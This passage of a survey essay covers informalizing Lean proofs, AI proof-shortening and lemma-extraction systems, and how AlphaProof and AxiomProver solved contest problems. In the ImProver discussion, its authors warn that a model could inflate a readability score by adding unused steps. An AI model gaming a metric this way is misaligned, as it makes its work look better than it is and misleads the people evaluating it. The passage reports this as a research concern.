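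The generated proof follows Lean's construction. The difficult case is a point y in the interior of the closed ball at distance exactly r from x. The Lean proof uses the line f(c) = x + c(y − x), which passes through y at c = 1. Points on this line can be in the closed ball only if c lies between −1 and 1, so 1 would have to be an interior point of the interval [−1, 1], which is impossible because it is an endpoint. The generated prose calls 1 an interior point but doesn't identify this as the contradiction. Two more sentences on inequalities follow, and then a statement that the proof is complete. In the Lean script, the contradiction is inside a call to `simp`, which is probably why it is missing from the prose.

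The fourth example, a problem from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad, reads well, but its Lean script contains English comments describing the main steps.

The library trial partly answers the objection. The accounts of Heron's formula and the closed ball contain details that would come only from the Lean proofs, which shows that the pipeline can translate without relying on recall. The trial doesn't show how often it does so. These two accounts are the clearest translations, but they also have the worst gaps, and the model could have written the smoothest accounts without reading any Lean. A formal proof that takes an unusual route to a familiar theorem would have been a better test, because recall and translation would then produce different texts.

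### Stronger models and their judges

By 2026 people were using much stronger models on much longer proofs. *AIProver* used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, to write English versions of nearly 59,000 theorems and proofs from Lean and Mizar libraries. The Lean proofs are mostly short, with a median of 159 words in English. The test set contains long Mizar proofs, typically several hundred lines each, with a median of about 700 words in English.

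The developers argue that informalization is the easier direction, for much the same reason Jiang and colleagues give. A formal statement includes every hypothesis, and a formal proof names each fact it uses, so the writer only has to put into words what is already there. They expect the writer's errors to be mostly omissions and paraphrases that change the meaning, which they say a judge can catch by comparing the two texts. The writer revises each draft until the judge, a separate language model called CriticLeanGPT, accepts it. Drafts that never pass go to a person.

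The argument is convincing for statements but less so for proofs. Mizar users write out intermediate claims and cite the facts behind them, but a Lean script that calls `simp` or `ring` doesn't name each fact it uses, as the proofs about matrices and Heron's formula show. The developers cite measurements from 2022 and 2023 that concern only statements. The Lipschitz argument in the older dataset was a different proof, not an omission or a drifting paraphrase. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, a model turned "if a product of spaces is regular, so is each factor" into its converse, which is hard to call drift. Both mistakes came from models weaker than current ones, which presumably make them less often.

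It is also unclear whether a judge would notice a substituted proof. CriticLeanGPT was trained to decide whether a Lean formalization captures the meaning of an English statement. *AIProver* states in a footnote about the system's rewards that there is no reliable way to check whether a formal proof and an English one match.

Even for statements, judge models have trouble accurately assessing translations by newer models. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 assess how two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translated English statements into Lean. It accepted 83% of each model's translations. A closer review of its 54 rejections found real translation errors in only four. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* examined a check with the opposite fault, which accepted many bad translations by a weaker model. A model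 that has to revise its text until an older judge accepts it may change sentences that were already correct.

No one seems to have published a score yet for how well the current frontier models turn whole formal proofs into prose. The published material is mostly instructions. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, includes a prompt for summarizing finished Lean proofs. It requires the summary to describe the strategy the Lean proof uses, preserve its dependencies and add no new arguments. The prompt also allows a related result from a paper as background. If that result differs from the theorem proved in Lean, the model must "follow the source paper and its completed proof", which is confusing because the paper and the proof might then disagree.

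Clear instructions may not be enough. In the trial by Bastounis and colleagues, a user explicitly asked ChatGPT-6 Astra to write a proof about symmetric matrices in Lean, but the chatbot left out the change of basis.

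## Shortening formal proofs and extracting lemmas from them

It makes sense to tidy a Lean proof as much as possible before translating it into English, because Lean can check the tidied proof but no program can reliably check the English against it. One can delete steps, reorder them or move them into lemmas, and after each change Lean's kernel checks whether the proof still establishes the theorem.

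*AXLE* (2026), a collection of programs for working with Lean, includes a tool that deletes tactics that do nothing and `have` steps that no later step uses. Each deletion may make other steps unnecessary, so the tool repeats the process until it finds nothing more to delete. For safety, it undoes any change that causes an error. A translator then has less irrelevant material to put into words.

A rewritten proof that passes Lean's check still proves the same theorem, but it may use a different argument, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, call any two such proofs "semantically equivalent". A faithful translation of a rewritten proof could therefore present an argument that the machine never found.

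### Cutting out a lemma

Lemma extraction means cutting a part out of a long proof and stating it as a result of its own, as Dahn did by hand for the Robbins problem. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, give a very small example, a Lean proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s for two sets s and t. The proof takes an arbitrary x and shows that if x is in one intersection, it is also in the other. Its dependency graph has two branches:

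```
definition of ∩ ──> x ∈ s ∩ t implies x ∈ t ∩ s ──┐

├──> s ∩ t = t ∩ s
definition of ∩ ──> x ∈ t ∩ s implies x ∈ s ∩ t ──┘
```

Both branches consist of the same three lines of Lean. They are two cases of a single lemma about any sets a and b, which the theorem can use twice:

```
definition of ∩ ──> LEMMA: x ∈ a ∩ b implies x ∈ b ∩ a ──> s ∩ t = t ∩ s
                          (with a = s, b = t
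                           and with a = t, b = s)
```

One reason to extract a lemma is repetition. Another is that many steps lead to a single conclusion, and the rest of the proof uses only that conclusion.

Extracting a lemma from a proof is mechanical once the block to extract has been chosen. Fu and colleagues wrote a Lean tactic that turns a marked block of a proof into a separate theorem and keeps only the variables that the block uses. If the block finishes its goal, that goal becomes the lemma. If the block only replaces a goal A with a new goal B, the lemma states that B implies A. Deciding where to cut and how general to make the lemma is much harder.

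### REFACTOR: learning where to cut

In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose which part of a proof to extract as a lemma. They used Metamath, a very simple proof assistant in which every step substitutes into an axiom or an earlier theorem. A Metamath proof is a tree that runs from the hypotheses to the conclusion, and any lemma hidden in it is a connected part of the tree.

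Zhou and colleagues made training examples by taking a proof from the library that cites a theorem and replacing the citation with that theorem's own proof. One such theorem states that if φ is true, then any ψ implies φ. The network then had to mark the inserted steps, and marking exactly those steps amounts to rediscovering the theorem. On theorems that had not been targets in training, the network marked every step correctly in 19.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% for a method that only looked for frequently repeated parts.

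The network did less well on the library's proofs as people had written them. Its selection formed a valid theorem in only 365 of about 22,000 proofs, and in 302 of these it had selected the whole proof. Removing those and the duplicates left 16 new theorems. Zhou and colleagues report that a rewritten library used them an average of 733.5 times each, but a single theorem accounts for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses. These 16 theorems and some 1,900 found in the artificially expanded proofs together saved about 400,000 steps across the library. A prover trained on the shortened library solved 632 of 2,720 test problems, up from 557.

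This is good evidence that the new theorems are useful to a prover, but much weaker evidence that they help people read proofs. A lemma that a library can use thousands of times is probably a routine logical step, whereas the lemma that explains a particular proof may occur only once.

### ImProver: length and readability as scores

*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite whole Lean proofs to improve a score. It adds the goal states to the proof as comments and looks up relevant library theorems and sample rewrites. The model writes several versions and uses Lean's error messages to correct them. If none works, ImProver returns the original proof.

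ImProver measures length by the number of tactics, and readability by the share of tactics that are `have` steps with an explicitly stated claim. Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2025) renamed the second measure from "Readability Metric" to "declarative metric" in the conference version of *ImProver*. The new name is more accurate, since the measure describes a style of writing and nobody had tested whether readers found that style easier. Ahuja and colleagues also warn that a model could raise the score by adding `have` steps that the proof never uses, and they try to prevent this by showing the model human-written examples.

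The results for length depended heavily on where the proofs came from:

| Proofs | Average reduction in tactics | Share of proofs shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* | 30.5% | 50.0% |
| Olympiad solutions | 18.9% | 34.6% |
| Mathlib | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| All together | 21.0% | 35.4% |

GPT-4o without the additional help shortened proofs by an average of 3.7%. When ImProver changed a proof's length, it removed 55% of the tactics on average. Mathlib proofs have less to remove because their writers already aim for short proofs, often at the expense of readability, according to the 2024 version. On the declarative measure, the share of `have` steps rose by an average of about 9 percentage points.

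Shortening a proof can lower its declarative score. The paper's opening example is a lemma from an olympiad solution in which everyone has exactly one partner and partnership is mutual. The lemma states that the partner of x's partner is x. The human proof has twelve tactics, including two `have` steps with stated claims. One identifies x's partner as y, and the other states that x equals w, the partner of y. ImProver's version has six tactics and states neither claim, and the declarative score drops to zero.

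### ProofOptimizer: training without human examples

AI provers write much longer proofs than people do. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) cite a Lean proof that the AI system Seed-Prover wrote for a 2025 olympiad problem. The proof has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. They wanted to train a small model to shorten such proofs, but there was no large collection of long proofs paired with short ones.

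The model therefore generated its own training examples. It started with 145,000 machine-written proofs and tried to write four shorter versions of each. Lean rejected the invalid ones. If the shortest valid version was at least 20% shorter than the original, it became training data, and the next round started from the shortened proofs. Gu and colleagues also trained a variant by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model in proportion to how much it shortened a proof.

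To shorten a new proof, ProofOptimizer first deletes tactics that do nothing. It then writes many candidate versions, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. After eight rounds, the average proof length had fallen from 334 to 75 tokens (small units of code) on miniF2F, and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Gu and colleagues report average reductions of 87% and 57%. These averages give every proof equal weight, regardless of length; the total length of the proofs fell by about 78% and 45%. Four olympiad proofs by Seed-Prover shrank by 44% to 54%, but the longest still had more than 20,000 tokens.

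Many of the shortened proofs also run faster, but a few are much slower. Gu and colleagues found that the model had usually slowed these proofs by replacing an efficient method with a brief instruction to try every case. This replacement changes the argument as well as the wording, and the shorter proof may well be less enlightening.

### An idea that disappears into `omega`

One of the Putnam proofs that ProofOptimizer shortened shows how an idea can get lost. A sequence begins with a(0) = 1 and a(1) = 2 and continues by the rule a(n) = 4a(n − 1) − a(n − 2). The main task is to show that 181 divides a(2015). The original proof has 324 tokens, and its most important line is this claim, shown without its justification:

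```lean
have h₁ : ∀ n : ℕ, a (n + 10) ≡ -a n [ZMOD 181]
```

In other words, ten places further along, the sequence has the opposite value, if one ignores multiples of 181. Since 181 divides a(5), it must also divide a(15), a(25) and eventually a(2015). The original then spends a dozen lines or so applying this rule. The shortened proof has 82 tokens and contains this claim instead:

```lean
have h₁ : ∀ n : ℕ, a (10 * n + 5) ≡ 0 [ZMOD 181]
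```

The justification is a short induction on n. Its main step rewrites the index, then uses two general-purpose tactics: `simp_all` to unfold the rule for the sequence and `omega` to do the arithmetic. The proof still moves ahead ten places at a time, but the shortened file no longer shows why this works. Unfolding the rule by hand gives a(m + 10) = 151316·a(m + 1) − 40545·a(m). The first coefficient is 836 times 181, so if 181 divides a(m), it divides a(m + 10) too.

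A translator would have to write "by arithmetic" or find a reason elsewhere. A language model might recall a well-known solution that expresses a(n) through powers of 2 + √3 and 2 − √3, but that would replace the proof's argument with a different one. The original proof isn't ideal either, since it applies its rule at six neighbouring places when one would do. The best version for a reader would keep the claim about a(n + 10) and cut most of what follows.

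In a simpler example, three linear equations determine a, b and c, and the theorem is that their product is −56. The original proof uses 214 tokens to find a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7 and multiply them. ProofOptimizer's 11-token version states that a = −4 and leaves the rest to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic, so the values of b and c never appear.

### Newer systems and what they optimize

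Most of the 2026 systems pursue goals that matter to people who maintain Lean code. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a searchable collection of 9,237 rewriting strategies, with notes on how each affects checking time and which versions of Lean it works with. They report reductions of over 70% on competition proofs and over 20% on research projects. They also found that length is a poor guide to checking time, because a short tactic can require a lot of computation. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (November 2026) describes an agent that proposes replacements for a benchmark of 60 proofs, and a separate program that keeps the best one Lean has verified. The paper compares proofs by length, compatibility and the computation needed to check them, none of which measures how well a person can follow a proof.

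ImProver 2 uses a small trained model and two new measures, one of which counts the different lemmas a proof names and gives a better score for fewer. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that `simp` or `omega` may rely on many facts without naming them. This is a serious flaw for readers, because replacing a named lemma with `omega` improves the score but removes a clue to the argument.

The other measure, modularity, counts the claims a proof establishes separately, with some safeguards against trivial ones. Optimizing for it can make a proof longer and clearer. One example is a theorem that the modal logic KD is weaker than KDB. The original proof cites a general lemma and leaves the rest to an automatic tactic. The new version gives the reason explicitly in two claims: KD is weaker if all its axioms are also axioms of KDB, and they are.

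These systems cut little from human-written research proofs. ImProver 2 removed an average of 0.33 tactics per proof. A version of GPT-5 given the same additional information did best, removing an average of 0.875.

### Extracting lemmas worth stating

Fu and colleagues prioritize extracting lemmas over shortening proofs. Their system, also called Proof-Refactor, selects parts of a proof, designs more general lemmas from them, proves those lemmas, and rebuilds the original proof using them. One language model edits the proof in Lean, while another suggests what to extract and how to state it.

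Their main example is another Putnam problem. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. The problem is to show that there is no sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, ... of compact sets of rational numbers such that every compact set of rationals lies inside some Kₙ. Suppose there were such a sequence. For each n, choose a rational number qₙ outside Kₙ and within 1/(n + 1) of 0. The set S consisting of 0 and all the qₙ is compact, but it doesn't lie inside any Kₙ, which is a contradiction.

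The machine-written original has 86 lines and spends many of them proving that S is compact, directly from the definition. This is a narrow connection, since the rest of the proof needs only the conclusion. A standard refactoring command for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, moved this part almost unchanged into a lemma about S and left 84 lines. Proof-Refactor got down to 52 by stating two general facts:

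- Every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set.
- If the n-th term of a sequence is always within 1/(n + 1) of x, the sequence converges to x.

The new proof then cites a Mathlib theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit forms a compact set. This replaces the direct proof that S is compact. The new proof is much easier to follow and keeps the main argument. The change seems sensible, though it would mislead a reader who wanted to know how the machine had proved compactness.

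Fu and colleagues had an AI judge score the results for structure, the quality of the lemma statements, the choice of tactics, reuse and human readability. They instructed it to penalize unused lemmas and broad tactics that conceal the main idea. On 96 PutnamBench proofs, Proof-Refactor averaged 4.18 for readability, compared with 3.67 for the standard command. Human reviewers applied the same criteria to 28 problems and agreed with the judge about which version was better in 75% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. In a smaller comparison, which Fu and colleagues describe as a comparison with the original proofs, Proof-Refactor lost on 52% of the problems and won on 39%, even though its average score was higher.

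### What a readability measure should count

Tactics, `have` steps and named lemmas are easy to count, but a program can improve each count without making the proof easier to read. A better measure would count only intermediate claims that the proof later uses, and give more weight to those a reader can understand without the surrounding proof. It would also account for how many assumptions the reader has to keep in mind and how much work each step leaves to a tactic. Lean's goal states and proof terms contain much of this information. For instance, the size of the proof term that `omega` produces roughly indicates how much the script leaves out.

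Even this would not settle which omissions matter, because routine algebra can produce as large a proof term as a decisive calculation. Someone would have to test the measure on readers to find the right balance.

None of these systems has had such a test. Ahuja and colleagues state that their measures in ImProver 2 are proxies and that they did not study what library maintainers prefer. Fu and colleagues' reviewers rated the quality of proofs, but their ratings don't show whether they understood one version better than another. A more informative experiment would give one group of readers the original proof and another the rewritten one, then ask both groups to explain the main idea or adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem. The same experiment with English translations of the two versions could show whether rewriting a proof before translating it leads to better prose.

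## Contest problems: AlphaProof and AxiomProver

Competition problems are good for checking whether a machine has found the usual argument. They are new each year, so a prover that attempts them promptly is unlikely to have memorized a solution, and the organizers later publish their own solutions. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) started a forum discussion in which Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, recommended comparing machine solutions with human ones. Myers would prefer many machine attempts at each problem, sorted by the essentially different solutions that people have found, to a comparison of one machine proof with one human proof.

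This section covers AlphaProof and AxiomProver because their Lean proofs are public and people have tried to explain them. Newer systems have already surpassed both at solving problems. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks at that year's Olympiad.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model proposes Lean tactics, a search tries them out, and the system learns from each proof that Lean accepts. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. People had translated the statements into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Gowers and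 Myers marked the four solutions and gave each full marks.

DeepMind published the Lean proofs with comments in English. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, explained that human Lean experts, not AlphaProof, had added the comments to help the public understand the proofs.

The second problem shows why the proofs needed comments. The task is to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same number g for all large n. The only solution is a = b = 1. The proof uses remainders on division by ab + 1. By Euler's theorem, there is an exponent m such that aᵐ and bᵐ both leave remainder 1. If n is large and one less than a multiple of m, then aⁿ leaves the same remainder as −b, because multiplying either by a gives remainder 1. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b and, by symmetry, bⁿ + a, and therefore divides g. Now let n be a large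 multiple of m. Then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1, and a must be 1. In the same way, b must be 1.

AlphaProof's proof is much the same as one of the official solutions, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay from before the 2025 Olympiad. However, it reverses the order, first showing that a = b = 1 would follow if ab + 1 divided g, then showing that ab + 1 does divide g. The individual steps are much stranger. The mathematician Floris van Doorn pointed out in the forum discussion that the proof begins by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. It solves the whole problem in the base case, and the induction step is then trivial because its goal is identical to the induction hypothesis. Van Doorn thought a contestant who wrote this would get full marks.

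A verbalization that preserved every step would have to open with "We argue by induction on 12," which matches the file but doesn't help a reader understand the proof. Prose that keeps the argument but drops some of the steps is clearly the better translation here.

### A long case split

The sixth problem was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, states it, f is a function from the rational numbers to themselves, and for every x and y at least one of these equations holds:

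```
f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y      or      f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)
```

One has to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for such a function. The answer is 2.

People usually start by proving general facts about f. It takes some work to show that f never takes the same value twice. Whichever equation holds, setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0, and setting y = −f(x) gives f(−f(x)) = −x. So f has an inverse, and f(r) + f(−r) is the difference between f(r) and the inverse of f at r. It remains to show that this difference takes at most one nonzero value, and to find a function for which it takes one. One such function sends x to 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. Here f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is a whole number and −2 otherwise.

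According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, AlphaProof appears to have proved no general facts of this kind. It instead worked through a very long series of cases. The essay reproduces the experts' comments on the core of the proof. Comments beside Lean code can describe a different argument from the one in the code, as in the Lipschitz example from the older dataset that Gao and colleagues examined. That seems unlikely here, since nobody would produce this case split from memory when the official solution is so much tidier. The comments thus give readers the machine's own argument, but not much idea of why the answer is 2.

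AlphaProof could also be very brief. One proof in the supplement to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, deals with a problem from the 2020 Olympiad in two steps. The problem concerns positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d with sum 1, and asks for a proof that

```
(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1
```

The first step, a familiar opening, cites the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to show that the product of the four powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second step proves the remaining polynomial inequality with `nlinarith`, supplying a few cubes such as (a − b)³. A translator could render the first step faithfully but would have to work out the second, because the script doesn't show how the cubes combine.

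### AxiomProver at the Putnam competition

The Putnam is an annual contest for North American university students. In December 2025 AxiomProver, a system built by the company Axiom, solved eight of the twelve problems in Lean within the exam time and the other four over the following days. Axiom published the proofs with a dependency graph for each, and its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) discusses most of them.

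Problem B4 is their main example of a machine and a person taking different routes. It concerns a table with n rows and n columns of whole numbers, none negative. All entries above the diagonal from bottom left to top right are 0, and each step right or down either leaves the number unchanged or raises it by 1. If N entries are nonzero and S is the sum of all entries, one must show that S ≤ (n + 2)N/3. In other words, the nonzero entries average at most (n + 2)/3. Here is the table from Axiom's picture, without its outer layer of zeros:

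```
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  1
0  0  1  1  2
0  1  2  2  3
0  1  2  3  4
```

The first official solution in the Mathematical Association of America's *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026) removes one layer of the table at a time. This requires the table to have enough 1s. Choose a 1 on the diagonal, say the one in the middle of this table. From each place on the diagonal above it, go down until you meet a 1, and from each place below it, go right until you meet a 1. (If the place already holds a 1, stay there.) No two places lead to the same 1, so the table contains at least n of them.

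Now subtract 1 from every nonzero entry, then delete the top row and the left column, which contain only zeros by this point. If the table had r entries equal to 1, the smaller table has the sum S − N and has N − r nonzero entries. It obeys the same rules, so by induction

```
S − N ≤ (n + 1)(N − r)/3,   which gives   3S ≤ (n + 4)N − (n + 1)r
```

Since r ≥ n and at most n(n + 1)/2 entries can be nonzero, (n + 1)r is at least 2N, and the claim follows. If every diagonal entry is zero, we can delete the top row and left column straight away and apply the claim to the smaller table.

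AxiomProver's Lean proof has 1,061 lines, 23 theorems and 1,433 tactics, according to Axiom's list of solutions. Axiom's staff describe it as a tedious case analysis of the rows and columns, dominated by four combinatorial lemmas, and say its structure is completely different from that of the human proof.

The commentary is mostly about the human proof. One of Axiom's mathematicians had found the matching between places on the diagonal and 1s, and the commentary presents it with a picture that Axiom clearly labels as its own work. The matching is the central step of the official solution, but it doesn't prove the inequality without the removal of layers, which the commentary leaves out. The commentary also doesn't state the four lemmas in AxiomProver's proof, and describes that proof only as long and dull.

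A proof that relies on properties of rows and columns might not be as dull as it sounds. *Solutions to the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng, 2025) gives a beautiful one by a user of the website Art of Problem Solving. Reversing the order of the nonzero entries in each row gives a second table, and doing the same in each column gives a third. All three tables have the sum S. At a nonzero place in row i and column j, the three entries are at most i + j − n, n + 1 − j and n + 1 − i. These bounds add up to n + 2, so 3S ≤ (n + 2)N.

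A long-winded Lean version of this argument could also look like a lot of bookkeeping about rows and columns. There is no particular reason to think AxiomProver found this argument, but Axiom's description doesn't rule it out. AxiomProver used only about 249,000 tokens on B4, roughly an eighth of what it used on the problem with the next-lowest count, so "raw case analysis" may describe the finished proof better than the search.

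### Which people?

Axiom's other example of different approaches is problem A4. The task is to find the smallest k for which 2,025 k × k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its two neighbours and with none of the others. (Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result.) Axiom's mathematicians easily ruled out k = 2 and suspected that the answer was 3, but found constructions for at most ten matrices. AxiomProver used matrices that each project space onto a line. Two different such projections commute exactly when their lines are perpendicular, so it is enough to find a circle of 2,025 lines in which only neighbours are perpendicular.

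The first official solution uses exactly the same projections as AxiomProver's proof, and Bhargava and colleagues mention them as a special case of their own construction. The contrast Axiom draws between human algebra and machine geometry is therefore only a contrast between AxiomProver and a few people at Axiom who hadn't thought of the idea.

B1 is similar. Every point of the plane is red or green, and whenever three points of one colour lie on a circle, its centre has that colour too. The task is to show that all points have the same colour. Axiom's mathematicians could follow the Lean proof only after drawing the configuration, a small example of informalizing a proof with a picture. Their sketch has three circles, and the Lean code they discuss concerns two circles that each pass through the other's centre. The second official solution starts from two such circles and adds a third,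 so the arguments look closely related. Axiom's mathematicians had used a different configuration of eight points.

For A5, the commentary does give the machine's argument in prose. The problem is to find which patterns of rises and falls allow the most arrangements of the numbers from 1 to n. Both AxiomProver and Axiom's team cut an arrangement at its largest or smallest number. The pieces on either side don't affect each other, so one can count them separately and use induction. Alternating patterns allow the most arrangements because they allow a cut at every position. Axiom explains the counting formula in a few sentences, while the Lean version of the whole proof takes 2,054 lines. The official solution instead transforms arrangements with one pattern into arrangements with another, so comparing the machine's proof with that solution alone would have wrongly suggested that people don't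 use the cutting argument.

### Easy for people, hard for machines, and the reverse

Calculus was the clearest example of a subject that people found easy but that was hard to formalize in Lean. In A2, AxiomProver needed the fact that cos x is at most 1 − 4x²/π² for x between 0 and π/2. This is obvious from a graph, but proving it is the most laborious part of the formal proof. In B2, the lemma that a certain quantity is positive takes more than 60 lines.

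By contrast, A6, which concerns powers of 2 dividing the terms of a rapidly growing sequence, stumped almost everyone at Axiom, including a mathematician who recognized the relevant theory. AxiomProver solved it in a little over four hours with a proof of only 588 lines. The proof differentiates power series in a way that Axiom calls clunky.

Combinatorics was AlphaProof's weak point. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past Olympiad problems, with up to 500 days of chip time for each. It solved 72.6% of the algebra problems and 75.7% of the number theory problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. One problem it failed to solve in 2024 was about a snail that has to cross a board of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. People naturally talk about the snail's strategy, but in Lean a strategy has to be a function from everything the snail has learned so far to its next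 path. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that DeepMind's team took over a day to state the problem.

Axiom's staff were therefore surprised when AxiomProver solved A3, a game in which two players change the digits of a string without repeating any earlier string. They think they were lucky, because the second player has a very simple winning strategy. In the official solution, this player always changes the first nonzero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, and there is little else to keep track of. The staff admit that they have no good explanation for what makes a problem hard for a machine.

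*AlphaProof and the IMO* suggested that such systems could produce straightforward solutions, but not yet anything people would consider creative. The sixth problem fitted that view well. AxiomProver's use of projections in A4 counts against it, because Axiom's own mathematicians had missed that idea.

In A4, most of the Lean code checks that the circle of lines exists. The official solution handles this in a short paragraph by choosing each line perpendicular to the one before while avoiding finitely many bad directions. A translator that kept the proportions of the Lean code would devote most of its text to this check and very little to the projections.

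## Erdős problem 728: a Lean proof written up as a paper

Axiom's mathematicians commented on AxiomProver's proofs but did not write them all out. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) turned a complete Lean proof into a paper and added a table matching the paper's lemmas to parts of the Lean file. The theorem answers a question from a public website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Sothanaphan describes it as the first problem on the site regarded as fully solved by an AI system on its own.

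### A question with unwanted answers

If a + b = n, then a!·b! always divides n!. Problem 728 asks how far a + b can exceed n if a!·b! only has to divide n!·k!, where k = a + b − n is the excess. The question needs a further condition, because a = n and b = k make the two products identical, and any excess is then possible for a trivial reason. The theorem in the paper therefore keeps a and b well away from 0 and n. For any constants 0 < c₁ < c₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) with

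```
εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n
a!·b!  divides  n!·(a + b − n)!
c₁ log n  <  a + b − n  <  c₂ log n
```

According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős had misstated the problem, and users of the website reconstructed the intended version only in the months before the solution. Tao thinks this helps explain why nobody had published an answer.

On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a first Lean proof by Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle had worked from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, and participants in the website's forum decided that it was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had agreed on. It replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof from the new argument. Boris Alexeev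 then used Aristotle to simplify that proof. Sothanaphan worked from the simplified file, so the paper is at least the fourth form of the argument, after GPT-5.2 Pro's text, Aristotle's Lean proof and the simplified version.

### Counting carries

The proof first chooses n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which leaves only m and k to find. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. After some cancelling, the requirement on factorials becomes

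```
C(m + k, k)  divides  C(2m, m)
```

One can check this separately for each prime p by comparing how many times p divides each side. For the right side, by Kummer's theorem, p divides C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when adding m to itself in base p.

The left side is the product of m + 1, m + 2, ..., m + k, divided by k!. Any k consecutive numbers include at most one more multiple of p than the numbers from 1 to k do, and the same holds for multiples of p², p³ and so on. After division by k!, the result therefore has at most as many factors of p as whichever of m + 1, ..., m + k has the most. So it is enough for doubling m to produce at least that many carries.

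For k = 2, the values m = 3 and m = 4 show how this works:

| m | Prime | m in that base | Carries when doubling m | Carries needed for m + 1 and m + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 2, since 4 = 2² |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1, since 5 is a factor |
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 1, since 6 is even |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1, since 3 divides 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1, since 5 is a factor |

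With m = 3, every prime has enough carries, and 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440. With m = 4, the prime 3 has too few, because 4 is written 11 in base 3 and adding it to itself produces no carries. So 6!·4! = 17,280 does not divide 8!·2! = 80,640.

Primes larger than 2k are never a problem. For example, if 7³ divides m + 2, then m ends in 665 in base 7, and all three digits are large enough to carry. The same happens whenever a power of a prime above 2k divides one of the k numbers after m.

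The proof uses a counting argument to handle the primes up to 2k. It sets k to about c log M for a large M, with c between c₁ and c₂, and considers all m from M to 2M. At least a third of the possible digits in any prime base force a carry, so a typical m has on the order of log M/log log M carries or more. The number needed is usually much smaller, on the order of log log M. An m can fail for a prime in two ways. It may have unusually few large digits, or one of the next k numbers may be divisible by an unusually high power of the prime. The proof bounds how many m fail in each way and adds these bounds over all primes up to 2k. The total is smaller than the number of candidates, so some m works for all these primes at once.

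The proof shows that a suitable m exists without identifying one, and its estimates work only for enormous numbers. For M = 10¹⁰⁰ and k = 230, it requires more than 55 carries in every base, but M has only 38 digits in base 457.

### What the paper keeps from the Lean file

Most of the 14 lemmas in the paper's main proof correspond to a named lemma in the Lean file or a short series of them. Kummer's theorem comes from Mathlib. The lemma about factors of consecutive numbers is unnamed in Lean and proved within a longer proof. Sothanaphan made it a separate statement, much as Dahn did with parts of the Robbins proof.

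Elsewhere the paper is shorter than the file. It cites the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a number has less than half the expected share of large digits, which the Lean file derives through several lemmas. The two also count the failing m slightly differently. The Lean proof uses a lemma about the proportion of numbers in an interval that leave certain remainders, while the paper works with the numbers themselves. Sothanaphan still includes the unused lemma and notes that the Lean file needs it. The main lemmas and the way they combine are the same, so the paper preserves the argument of the simplified file, though not every step.

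The table is useful evidence because a language model could have written a correct and similar-looking proof from the older literature. Carl Pomerance used carries to study divisors of C(2m, m) in a 2015 paper. When forum participants asked about the new proof, Pomerance replied that modifying the 2015 argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to the one about consecutive numbers. But the new paper contains details that seem to come from the file, such as the unused lemma and an inequality with a margin of 3 that the written proof doesn't require.

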